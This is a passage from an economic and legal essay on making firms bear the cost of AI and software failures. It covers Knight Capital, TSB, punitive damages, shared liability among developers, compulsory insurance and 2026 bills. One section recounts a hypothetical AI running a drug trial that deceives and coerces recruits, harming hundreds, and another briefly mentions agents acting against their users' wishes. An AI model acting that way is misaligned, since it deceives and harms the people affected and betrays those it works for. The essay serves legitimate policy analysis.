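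Knight's owners bore most of the loss. Its shares fell by about three-quarters in two days, and the investors who rescued it with $400 million received the right to most of its equity. The Commission also fined Knight $12 million under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of the orders they send to exchanges. Traders on the other side of Knight's mistaken orders often gained what the firm lost.

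Limited liability and contract terms therefore explain little of Knight's carelessness. Even if a missed server had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing such a loss, a second person's check would have been worth $46,000 to Knight, far more than an hour of a technician's time. The obvious explanation is that Knight checked too little. Competition may have contributed, since a firm that wasn't ready on the programme's first day risked losing business to rivals.

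However, the owners came close to passing part of the loss on to others. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, split between shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. The company had been worth about $1 billion. If the market had moved sharply before Knight closed those positions, its trading partners might have been left with losses that Knight could not pay.

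### TSB's lost weekend

When the Spanish bank Sabadell bought the British bank TSB in 2015, TSB still relied on the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, Sabis, built a replacement, and TSB moved its customers' records to it over a weekend in April 2018. The records arrived safely, but the system began to fail as soon as customers tried to use it. Many could not reach their accounts online, by phone or in branches, and TSB did not return to normal until December.

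The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022 for not properly managing the risks of the move or of relying on an outside supplier, Sabis. Sabis depended on dozens of other companies, and TSB had not done enough to confirm that they were ready. The law firm Slaughter and May, which investigated for TSB's board, found that the bank had set a date for the move and then fitted the work to it, and that it had tested only one of the two data centres for its ability to cope with real use.

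TSB put the cost of the failure at £330 million in 2018 alone, which its owner, Sabadell, ultimately bore. Some 80,000 customers switched to other banks that year. Customers were harmed too, and made more than 225,000 complaints. The regulators put their redress at £32.7 million, an average of about £6 for each of TSB's 5.2 million customers. Many customers suffered little or no harm, but those who spent days trying to pay a bill were not necessarily compensated in full.

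The best explanation is again too little checking, this time of a supplier's work. Delay was also expensive, because TSB had to keep paying Lloyds for the old system, while the benefit of more testing was uncertain. The contract with Sabis is a less likely cause than an outside vendor's liability cap would be, because Sabadell owned both TSB and Sabis and could gain nothing by shifting the loss between them.

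The Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 under the rules that hold named managers responsible. That is about 0.02% of what the failure cost the bank. If managers had only fines of this size to fear, they would have little reason to delay a profitable project.

Two cases can't establish which cause is most common, and regulators' documents are more likely to identify some causes than others. A regulator investigates whether a firm broke rules on testing and supervision, so its findings are about failures in those areas. It has no reason to ask whether the firm's owners would have demanded more tests if they had stood to lose more.

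### Do the owners pay?

Operational losses seem to cost shareholders more than the amount lost. J. David Cummins, Christopher Lewis and Ran Wei examined 403 losses at banks and 89 at insurers between 1978 and 2003, each of at least $10 million, in *The market value impact of operational loss events for US banks and insurers* (2006). When news of a loss came out, the firm's market value fell on average by significantly more than the loss. In an extreme example, Knight's shares lost roughly $750 million in value after a $460 million loss.

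Investors may have expected customers to leave, or may have taken the loss as a sign of poor controls and more losses to come. Roland Gillet and colleagues later found that in cases of internal fraud, market value fell by more than the announced loss. They interpreted the extra fall as damage to the firm's reputation. McLemore and Mihov cite a study of five financial firms whose share prices also fell after incidents involving AI.

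This is good evidence against the simplest account of underpricing, in which owners hardly notice operational failures. If the owners of a large firm lose $1.50 for every dollar the firm has to pay, they would want the hypothetical safeguard when the firm expected to pay at least about $890 million of the $5 billion, instead of $1.33 billion. Investors' reactions can therefore restore some of the incentive that owners lose when contracts and courts leave harm with outsiders.

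They can't make up for all of it, because limited liability still caps what shareholders can lose, and the managers who chose the system may have left before the share price falls. Cummins and colleagues studied only losses that became public, which may have hurt firms more than undisclosed losses of the same size.

A falling share price doesn't prove that investors had misjudged the risk, either. If they knew that a bank had a 1% chance of losing $1 billion, they would reduce its value by only $10 million beforehand. If the loss then happened, its value would fall by the other $990 million.

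### Higher losses and underpricing

The extra losses at banks with more AI would be worth accepting if the gains were larger and the banks had expected the losses. For the median bank in McLemore and Mihov's study, the extra losses were about $48 million a year, or less than 0.03% of its assets. AI could cover that with a small increase in income or a small cut in expenses. McLemore and Mihov cite studies in which AI increased sales and innovation, although one found no sign that it made firms more efficient.

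Frame and colleagues studied both the gains and the losses from financial patents. Banks that patented more gained a larger share of the market, but investors did not value them more highly relative to their assets. Operational losses may have offset the gains. But the innovation did not make the banks less valuable, so the results give no sign that the banks were harming their shareholders by taking on too much risk.

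The finding on risk management is harder to fit with good foresight. If better controls could have prevented much of the extra loss, a bank that foresaw it would probably have strengthened them before expanding its use of AI. But controls cost money, and nobody has shown that the banks with weak ones would have saved more than they spent. Losses also rise and then fall after an investment, which could mean that banks were surprised and then learned, or that they expected faults in new systems and accepted a bad year.

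A more basic problem is that operational losses measure what a bank pays, not the harm it causes. Its reports include customers' losses only to the extent that fines and settlements make the bank cover them. If a faulty model wrongly rejects a borrower who never learns of the error, the borrower's loss does not appear. If the hypothetical firm with $200 million were a bank, it would report a loss of about $200 million from a $5 billion disaster.

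The records therefore leave out the costs that banks have most reason to ignore. Operational losses may even rise because the law is making banks pay for more of the harm they do. When a court awards compensation to customers who would once have received nothing, the bank reports a larger loss although the harm is the same.

The Federal Reserve could at least check whether banks foresee their own losses by comparing the operational losses they forecast before investing in AI with those they later reported. Large banks already make such forecasts for the Fed's stress tests, which examine whether they could survive a severe recession. Testing whether banks ignore other people's losses would also require records of what failures cost customers, including those who were never compensated.

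## Strict liability, punitive damages and shared liability

Banks' loss records leave out harm that the banks never have to pay for. Lawmakers and judges could bring more of that harm into firms' accounts by making it easier for victims to collect damages. For a tail risk, though, this helps only if the firm has enough money to pay. Two more ambitious proposals would collect the money in other ways, one through punitive damages for smaller failures and the other by making rival firms share liability.

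### What a victim has to prove

Victims who sue for negligence need evidence of carelessness. According to an article in Lawfare, courts treat a breach of industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, but a new kind of automated system may have no settled standards to breach.

Suppose the hypothetical firm has $10 billion, so it could pay for the whole disaster, and let q be the chance that victims could prove the safeguard was missing. Without the safeguard, the firm expects to pay q × $25 million a year. With it, the firm owes nothing. The firm will buy the safeguard if q is at least 24%, which seems achievable because a safeguard is either there or not. Other kinds of care, such as how many unusual cases the engineers tested before release, are harder to see. If victims had only a 10% chance of proving that the firm skimped on such tests, then tests as effective as the safeguard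 would be worth just $2.5 million a year to the firm.

Under strict liability the same tests are worth $22.5 million a year, even if no court could tell that the firm had skipped them. This weakens Shavell's case for negligence as the better rule for poorer firms, which assumes that courts can see how much care a firm took. If victims can prove carelessness only half the time, a firm facing negligence needs $2.4 billion in assets before it buys the safeguard, up from $1.2 billion when proof is certain. Under strict liability it needs $1.33 billion. Negligence loses its advantage once the chance of proof falls below 90%.

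Courts applying negligence also don't consider whether a firm should have automated in the first place. In Daniel Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares this to a car accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. A firm that has the safeguard owes nothing under negligence, so it will automate for any saving above $6 million, although the full social cost is $8.5 million. A system that saves $7 million would earn the firm $1 million a year and cost society a net $1.5 million.

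US courts have two ways to apply strict liability to software, and neither fits most deployers well. The first, product liability, covers only commercial sellers, so it would not cover a bank that builds a lending system for its own use. Victims also usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which Weil considers close to proving negligence. The second is a doctrine for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Weil thinks courts could extend it to AI systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals, but does not expect them to do so unprompted. Even if they did, the doctrine would be very unlikely to cover an ordinary lending program.

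Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, suggests a compromise in which courts would let a case go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong. That would help someone whose account an AI agent had emptied, but probably not someone whose mortgage application it had wrongly refused.

None of these rules makes much difference to the firm with $200 million. The safeguard is worth $0.9 million a year to that firm under strict liability and at most $1 million under negligence.

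### Charging for disasters through smaller failures

Weil proposes making companies pay in advance for disasters too large for them to pay for afterward. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. Courts normally use these to punish outrageous conduct, but Weil would use them to charge the company for the larger risk it took.

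His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough people honestly, it deceives and coerces them, and a few hundred suffer health effects. They can sue for their own injuries, and the company can pay. But the company could not have been sure that a system willing to coerce people would stop there, so the court would also make the company pay for the catastrophes it risked.

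Let p be the yearly chance of the disaster, L its cost, A the firm's assets and m the number of minor failures with the same cause that the firm can expect each year. The award for each minor failure is then

p × (L − A) / m

The firm with $200 million in assets could not pay $4.8 billion of the disaster's cost, an average of $24 million a year. If a minor failure with the same cause happens once every five years, an award of $120 million each time, which the firm can pay from its assets, would also cost it an average of $24 million a year. This example assumes that the safeguard makes both kinds of failure ten times rarer, and it ignores the small cost of compensating the victims of minor failures.

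| $ million a year | Saving | Cost of safeguard | Expected payment for disasters | Expected punitive damages | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguard | 10 | 0 | 1 | 24 | −15 |
| With safeguard | 10 | 6 | 0.1 | 2.4 | +1.5 |

The last column now matches the value to society. The firm buys the safeguard, although it is as poor as before.

The award doesn't have to be exact. In this example, any amount between about $28 million and $195 million would lead the firm to automate with the safeguard. With a smaller award, the firm would leave the safeguard out, and with a larger one, it would give up a useful system.

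After paying one award, the firm has $80 million left, which is too little to pay a second in full. If it rebuilds its assets by $10 million a year, it needs four years before it can do so, and an unprotected system has about a 59% chance of another minor failure in that time. The threat of an award therefore mainly deters a firm that has not yet had its first failure.

For the worst risks, a company may be unable to pay even the damages for a minor failure. Weil describes a system with a 0.01% chance of causing a million deaths and a 0.0001% chance of wiping out humanity, which is roughly 8,100 expected deaths. Filan says US agencies value a life at $10 million, which would put the charge at about $81 billion. If the developer could expect only one lawsuit before the catastrophe, that one award would have to cover the full charge, and very few companies could pay it.

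### What could go wrong with the awards

The scheme works only when the risk of a disaster comes with a risk of smaller, similar failures. Weil argues that the smaller failures don't have to happen, because a company that expects to pay for them will take care to avoid them. But in *The limits of liability* (2024) he concedes that the method fails for risks unlikely to give any warning. Software can fail that way. Knight Capital's old trading function lay unused for years before it nearly ruined the firm in 45 minutes, so there was no earlier victim who could have sued.

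Courts would also have to estimate the larger risk. Suppose the true chance of the $5 billion disaster was 1 in 200. If a jury thought it was 1 in 2,000, the award would be only $12 million and the firm would leave the safeguard out. If the jury thought it was 1 in 20, the award would be $1.2 billion, and the threat of bankruptcy would stop the firm from automating at all. Errors this large are easy to imagine, since even ten years of records provide almost no information about the odds.

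Weil expects each side to call experts, as in other cases that involve technical questions. A jury would have to decide what risk the company should have seen when it released the system, which is easier than estimating the danger of AI in general. Companies would respond to the average award, so even large mistakes would be tolerable if juries didn't consistently err in one direction. But juries would probably lean towards overestimating the risk, because they consider it just after a frightening failure, when people tend to exaggerate the chance of another.

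The economist Robin Hanson has proposed limiting juries' discretion with a formula that raises damages according to how many dangerous features from a checklist are present. Weil finds that formula arbitrary, but would welcome one with quantities that juries could estimate more easily. He also argues that regulation requires more knowledge than his scheme does, because a regulator has to know what would make a system safe as well as how dangerous it is.

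A harder problem is that the cheapest way to avoid the awards may not prevent the disaster. Suppose a $1 million filter stops nine-tenths of the minor failures but no disasters. If the award stays at $120 million, the filter costs the firm $4.4 million a year including expected damages, while the real safeguard costs it $8.5 million. The firm buys the filter, and the chance of disaster stays at 1 in 200. The court could raise the award to make up for the drop in minor failures, but each award would have to be $1.2 billion, which the firm can't pay.

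Weil shares this worry. He would make the award depend on how far the measures that would have prevented the minor harm would also have reduced the larger risk. A firm would then gain little from the filter, because the failures it prevents would lead to only small awards. But small awards would also fail to charge the firm for most of the disaster risk. The scheme works properly only where the same safeguard prevents both kinds of failure.

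Liability can lead companies to hide risks as well as reduce them. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. If a firm tests its system and finds a 1-in-200 chance of disaster, plaintiffs could later use that finding as evidence against it.

#### Constitutional limits

US law allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so plaintiffs seeking the awards Weil proposes would face the difficulty of proving fault, which strict liability avoids. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued long ago that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which an injurer escapes payment. That argument doesn't depend on recklessness, but courts have not adopted it. Weil told Filan that he doesn't expect courts to follow his advice either, though he thinks lawyers should try to persuade them. State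 legislatures could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness.

Punitive damages must satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's compensation would be acceptable. A minor failure would therefore usually have to do at least $13 million of harm to support a $120 million award. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court held that juries can't use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, although they may consider the risk to others when judging how bad its conduct was.

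Weil thinks a statute might satisfy the court's concern for fair notice, because companies would know in advance what they could owe. Notice does less to resolve the problem under *Philip Morris*, because most of the award would be for harm to people who are not in court and have not yet been injured.

### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman proposes that if a leading AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other leading developers would have to cover the rest. A formula based on computing power, model size and AI revenue would set each developer's share. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty associations, through which US insurers pay the claims of an insurer that has failed.

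Suppose five developers have $1 billion each, and each has a 1-in-200 chance per year of causing a $5 billion disaster. If one does, it loses everything and the other four pay $1 billion each, so the victims receive full compensation. Each developer then expects to pay $5 million a year for its own disasters and $20 million for its rivals'.

The developer's own reason to take care has not changed, because the $6 million safeguard still saves it only $4.5 million a year. But the safeguard also saves each of its four rivals $4.5 million, so together they would pay up to $18 million to have it installed. If all five agreed to install safeguards, each would spend $6 million and save $22.5 million.

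Friedman expects this to make developers watch one another, share safety tools and agree on common practices and outside audits. They might also form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as many large US law firms have done. It could refuse cover to members that don't meet minimum standards and charge riskier members more. Friedman's shorter account of the proposal, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, argues that developers know better than regulators which safety measures work.

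A developer would still be tempted to break the agreement, because leaving out the safeguard saves it $6 million and costs it only $4.5 million, so somebody has to check that it complies. If an inspection costs $2 million, any one rival would gain from paying for it but would prefer another rival to pay. Five companies can probably solve this by splitting the bill. They may find it harder to inspect a competitor's most valuable secrets, or to make the competitor change anything if it refuses.

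Careful developers could pay heavily for careless ones. If four of the five have the safeguard, each of the four expects to pay $0.5 million a year for its own disasters and $5 million for the fifth developer's. Friedman's formula is meant to charge safer companies less, but it uses computing power, model size and revenue, which measure a developer's size rather than its care. Two developers of the same size would owe the same share even if only one had the safeguard. If the formula reflected care, so that installing the safeguard reduced a developer's share of its rivals' losses by just a tenth, the developer would save another $2 million a year. That would be enough to make the safeguard worth buying without any pressure from rivals.

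Rivals who meet to discuss safety can also agree to delay products, raise prices or set standards that keep newcomers out. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would survive US antitrust law and suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. With an exemption that broad, someone would need to check that the agreements were really about safety.

Friedman's main rule makes the responsible company exhaust its own money before losses are spread to its rivals, so it has no more reason to be reckless than under ordinary limited liability. Friedman would consider exceptions for a company whose survival mattered to everyone, perhaps because it was close to a safety breakthrough, but most developers in trouble would claim to qualify. Requiring the rescued company to repay its rivals over time would preserve some of the penalty.

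#### Thousands of deployers

The incentive to monitor other firms nearly disappears in a large group. Suppose 1,000 deployers like the hypothetical firm, with $200 million each, share whatever damages the firm responsible for a disaster can't pay. Each disaster costs every other firm about $4.8 million, so with five disasters a year, each firm expects to pay $24 million a year for the others. But if one firm installs the safeguard, each of the others saves only about $21,600 a year, which is too little for any of them to send an inspector.

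A deployer that installed the safeguard would still owe $24 million a year for the rest, so it would do better to stop automating. Shared liability would then work like a tax on every deployer, careful or not, and drive out useful systems along with dangerous ones. Because members of the pool rely on the same few models, one fault could also bankrupt many of them at once.

A mutual could inspect on behalf of all 1,000 firms, but then its inspections and prices would reduce the risk, rather than the rivals' interest in monitoring one another. Friedman's proposal makes more sense for a few developers, who could prevent a fault in a shared model from reaching the deployers.

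### Bills before lawmakers in late 2026

The White House has said it wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that US law covers agents that act against their users' wishes, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Several bills in Congress would fill that gap. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

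Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. The bill is unusual because it would apply directly to operators. If prosecutors could charge individuals, criminal liability might also deter managers at a firm too poor to pay damages. But the bill would cover only hacking, so it would not affect a lending system that made bad decisions.

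Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released on 7 October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The AI LEAD Act, proposed in 2025, would apply product liability to AI. The bill's text, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, counts financial injury as harm, so it could help victims whose claims the economic-loss rule now bars. Deployers could be liable for misusing or modifying a system, but they could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent (National Law Review, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025).

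The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a stricter model bill for US states in July 2026. The bill, summarized in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable when those models cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. Victims could collect the full amount from any developer in the chain. Contracts that make others cover a developer's liability would be void.

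Deployers would be exempt from this new liability, though victims could still sue them under existing law. The exemption makes sense if the danger lies in the model, which a small business can't test or repair, but it also covers a deployer that ignores a safeguard only the deployer can install. A purely financial loss of $5 billion might not count as catastrophic harm.

Senators were also negotiating a federal duty of care for AI developers in September 2026. The commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Most US liability law comes from the states, so the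 wording of that override could matter more to victims than the new duty. Weil warns that judges sometimes read federal rules as replacing lawsuits, and recommends a clause that expressly preserves those lawsuits.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, focuses on oversight. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis of the act, lists independent audits, transparency reports and incident reports among the bill's requirements. The bill would override state law in three areas but leave states free to regulate deployment. Courts would need to estimate how often minor failures occur to set Weil's awards, and incident reports could help.

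The EU has withdrawn the AI Liability Directive, but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules after recent incidents involving AI agents.

#### Protection in return for disclosure or audits

Other bills would reduce liability. Illinois's SB 3444, filed in February 2026, covers almost the same catastrophes as the Future of Life Institute's model bill but would protect developers from lawsuits over them. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published safety and transparency reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). According to the Illinois General Assembly's summary of *SB3444* (2026), a developer could also comply by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or making a suitable agreement with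 a federal agency. OpenAI supported the bill, but Anthropic did not.

The effect of such a shield depends on what a company must do to earn it. Suppose a developer with $10 billion faces the $5 billion disaster. If publishing reports is enough to escape liability, the safeguard is worth nothing to the developer except as protection against a finding of recklessness. If an auditor must confirm that the safeguard works, installing it saves the developer $25 million a year in expected payments, slightly more than under strict liability. The stricter shield encourages care, but victims of the remaining 1-in-2,000 failures get no compensation. For a developer with $200 million, even that shield is worth only $1 million a year.

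California's proposed SB 813 would rely on a kind of audit. Private organizations would certify AI models, and the bill would protect certified models from many injury and property claims. Material Tech's *Who's Liable for AI Harms?* objects that this would remove companies' main incentive to make their systems safe before release and would place a heavy burden on the certifiers.

The federal RISE Act, proposed in 2025, would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports that developers would have to publish how they tested a model and how it is known to fail, and update those documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a flaw. They would lose the protection if they missed the deadline or acted recklessly. The professionals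 would remain liable to their clients, so a doctor who relied on a bad treatment plan could be liable for harm that the developer might have prevented more cheaply.

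## Compulsory insurance, minimum assets and capital requirements

A liability rule does not give a firm the assets to pay what it owes. Governments can address this in advance by requiring the firm to buy insurance, hold a minimum amount of assets or, as banks must, raise enough money from its owners to absorb heavy losses. All three make more money available to cover losses, but they differ in how much they reward the firm for reducing the risk.

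### Insurance or assets

Suppose the law makes the firm with $200 million insure the whole $5 billion loss. The firm can easily afford the premium, even though it could never cover the loss itself. At a fair price, the insurance costs $25 million a year without the safeguard. With the safeguard, the insurance and the safeguard together cost $8.5 million a year, so the firm installs it. The firm then gains $1.5 million a year from automating, the same as society does.

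A minimum-asset rule changes which firms may automate but not their incentives. A minimum of about $1.33 billion would admit only firms that buy the safeguard voluntarily, while a minimum of $500 million would also admit firms that don't buy it. Under either minimum, the firm with $200 million must stop automating. This avoids a loss to society of $15 million a year, but the $1.5 million gain that compulsory insurance would have produced is also lost.

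In Shavell's version of compulsory insurance, a firm can count its own assets towards the required sum, so a firm with $10 billion would need no policy. Shavell finds that if insurers can observe how much care a firm takes, the best rule of this kind always works better than the best minimum asset requirement. A firm that meets an asset minimum still takes too little care if it could cause more harm than it can pay for, whereas an insured firm's premium falls when it takes precautions.

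The best asset minimum is always lower than the possible harm. A firm with $4.9 billion has almost as much to lose as society does, so banning it would prevent very little harm and might stop a useful project. Shavell proves that some minimum is worthwhile if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm when nobody takes care. This is true in the running example, where the gain is $10 million and the expected harm is $25 million. If automation saved $40 million a year, even the unprotected system would be worth $15 million a year to society, and an asset rule would ban poorer firms from running it.

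Moral hazard makes compulsory insurance less useful if the insurer can't tell whether the firm has the safeguard. The insurer then charges $25 million either way, and the firm stops automating, so society loses nothing but misses the $1.5 million gain.

Insurance can also weaken a firm's incentives because the premium reduces what the firm has left to lose. A firm with $1.34 billion has just enough at stake for the safeguard to be worth buying. If it needed another $3.7 billion of cover, the premium without the safeguard would be about $18 million. Paying that would leave the firm with $1.32 billion, which is too little to justify buying the safeguard. Premiums for rare failures are small compared with a firm's assets, so this effect matters only in borderline cases.

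Shavell gives an example in which a minimum asset rule does better than compulsory insurance. Half the people who want to take part in a risky activity own 20 and half own 50, and an accident would do 100 of harm. Spending 2.49 on care cuts the chance of an accident from 15% to 10%, which reduces expected liability by 2.50 for a person with 50 but by only 1 for a person with 20. A minimum of 50 therefore admits only people who take care. Compulsory insurance admits poorer people who take no care, unless the required coverage is high enough to make them stay out. But coverage that high also raises premiums so much for the richer people that care is no longer worthwhile for them. The result depends on a difference of 0.01 between the benefit and cost of care, so it doesn't show that asset rules often do better.

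Shavell favours full compulsory insurance for firms that endanger strangers whenever insurers can observe how much care the firms take. A person may be too poor to pay the premium for a worthwhile activity, but a firm can borrow against its expected profits to pay it. Shavell considers better incentives a stronger reason for these rules than compensation, because lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims. In one study, victims received only 42% of what defendants paid.

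Asset rules may need to be stricter when care reduces the size of an accident instead of its probability. In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh show that it could then be best to ban people who can't pay for the harm from the activity completely. The running example suggests why. The firm with $200 million would gain nothing from a daily lending limit that shrank the disaster from $5 billion to $1 billion, because it would lose everything either way.

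### Texas makes its oil producers post bonds

The best evidence on such requirements comes from oil and gas. A 2001 Texas law made producers obtain a bond, a promise by an insurer or bank to pay the state if the producer fails to clean up after itself. The amounts were modest, at $25,000 for a producer with up to ten wells, $50,000 for one with up to 99 and $250,000 for larger ones. An insurer that pays out on a bond can normally demand the money back from the producer, so the producer still has a reason to take care.

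Boomhower (2019) used the state's records to measure what changed in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*. Large producers could already pay for most of the damage they might do, so the law should have affected mainly small ones. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, compares violations of water-protection rules in the two years before and after the law. Violations by large producers hardly changed, while those by small producers fell noticeably. An industry-wide change, such as a fall in the oil price, would probably have affected both groups.

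Some of the improvement came from firms leaving the market. Insurers based premiums on a producer's safety record and its ability to pay for damage, and the producers with the worst records went out of business. Many other small producers cut their output. Boomhower found that most of the production these firms gave up moved to larger firms with better records. Some high-cost production stopped, which may have cost society more than it was worth.

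This is what one would expect if small producers had been underpricing their risks. The wells were as dangerous as before, but their owners had to bear more of the cost. The bonds themselves covered very little of the damage the wells could cause. According to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, sealing an old well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, so a $25,000 bond covering ten wells would pay to seal only one of them, and only if it was cheap to seal. Much of the effect therefore probably came from insurers' decisions about whom to cover and at what price.

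The law did not solve the problem of abandoned wells. In April 2026, Texas had more than 12,000 wells without a solvent owner, 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026). Texas is not unusual. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of 13 states, required bonds were too small to cover the average cost of sealing an abandoned well.

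Owners can also sell their wells. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms. The new owners produced about as much from them but were less likely to seal them. A company could sell an ageing automated system in the same way, so an insurance mandate would have to require each new owner to buy enough cover for the harm the system could do.

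Oil producers also break water rules often enough that insurers can judge them by their records. The hypothetical firm would probably have a clean record with or without its safeguard, so an insurer would have to inspect the system to find out whether the safeguard was in place.

### The layers of nuclear liability

In the 1950s, US electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear plants without insurance, which they could not get at an affordable price. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory, channelled claims to the plants' operators and added a second layer of money above the private policies. Nuclear insurers inspect the plants they cover.

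| Layer | Who pays | Amount | How each operator's charge varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A pool of private insurers | About $500 million per site | Partly with the results of inspections |
| Second | Every reactor operator, after an accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or some $16 billion together with the first layer | The maximum is the same for every reactor |
| Beyond both | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount | Not applicable |

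At first the government provided the second layer and charged operators a fee for each plant, equal to the plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed rate. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that such a fee could influence only one safety decision, how large a plant to build.

The present second layer is also flat. Suppose an accident at one of about 95 reactors did $5 billion of harm to outsiders. The insurers would pay the first $500 million, and the operators would share the remaining $4.5 billion at about $47 million per reactor. If that reactor's operator could buy a safeguard with the same price and effect as the one in the running example, its premium under a perfectly priced policy would fall by $2.25 million a year. Its expected share of the second layer would fall by only $0.2 million, while the other operators would save $20 million between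 them. The operator's own savings would not cover the safeguard's $6 million price.

Nuclear operators have reasons besides insurance to be careful. An accident can destroy a reactor worth billions of dollars, and government inspectors can shut down a dangerous plant, so it is hard to tell how much of the industry's safety record is due to insurance.

The insurers seem to have judged the risk well. The insurance pool, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers and adds surcharges for plants that do badly in its inspections. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected about one serious accident in every 400 years of running a reactor. A government report had put the figure at one in 20,000 years, and a later analysis of actual accidents was closer to the insurers' estimate. But premiums include a margin for profit and uncertainty, so that estimate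 may reflect caution as well as good judgement.

### Whether insurers would make AI safer

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to help the market grow. Officials hoped that insurers would learn which protections worked and charge less to companies that used them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that the market grew but did little for security.

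Most insurers relied on long questionnaires, but a company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if it did so badly. Insurers set most premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security could expect to pay about the same. Insurers also supplied lawyers, who sometimes discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong because plaintiffs might use the findings in court. That left insurers with less evidence about which protections worked.

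Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder to assess, and think an insurer that demanded thorough inspections would lose customers to one that didn't. They would rather governments required tests, audits and incident reports. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they make an exception for risks such as crashes by self-driving cars, which are hard to hide and may be frequent enough for insurers to predict.

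Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have begun to improve. They now scan customers' systems continuously and broadly agree on some basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. Trout also argues that a crude premium that rises with the scale of a firm's operations still discourages the firm from taking on too much risk, even if it doesn't reward the firm for being careful.

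The running example shows when this defence works. The table gives the value to society of the choice the firm with $200 million would make if automation saves $10 million a year and if it saves $40 million.

| Value to society ($ million a year) | No insurance | Compulsory insurance, same premium with or without the safeguard | Compulsory insurance, lower premium with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
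| Automation saves $10 million | −15 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Automation saves $40 million | +15 | +15 | +31.5 |

In the first case, the crude premium stops the firm from automating, which achieves most of what an ideal premium would. In the second case, the firm pays the $25 million, automates without the safeguard and does as much harm as before. Insurers' ability to recognize a safeguard therefore matters more as automation becomes more valuable.

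Trout also cites cyber insurers' profits. Insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack. They evidently charged enough overall, partly because their policies limited or excluded the largest losses. This is consistent with Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint that insurers can stay solvent without making anyone safer.

#### A narrow mandate

The two sides agree that insurers won't make AI much safer if governments leave the market alone. Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, proposes a narrow mandate. Only the few developers of the most advanced models would have to insure, and only against named catastrophes such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Their policies would have to cover about $2 billion or more, and they could not use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

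Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse such large policies, so the government would encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer. If they did not, it would make the insurance industry provide the cover through a joint pool, as nuclear insurers do. Either organization would probably be the only one of its kind, so it could pay for safety research without worrying that a rival would copy the results and undercut it.

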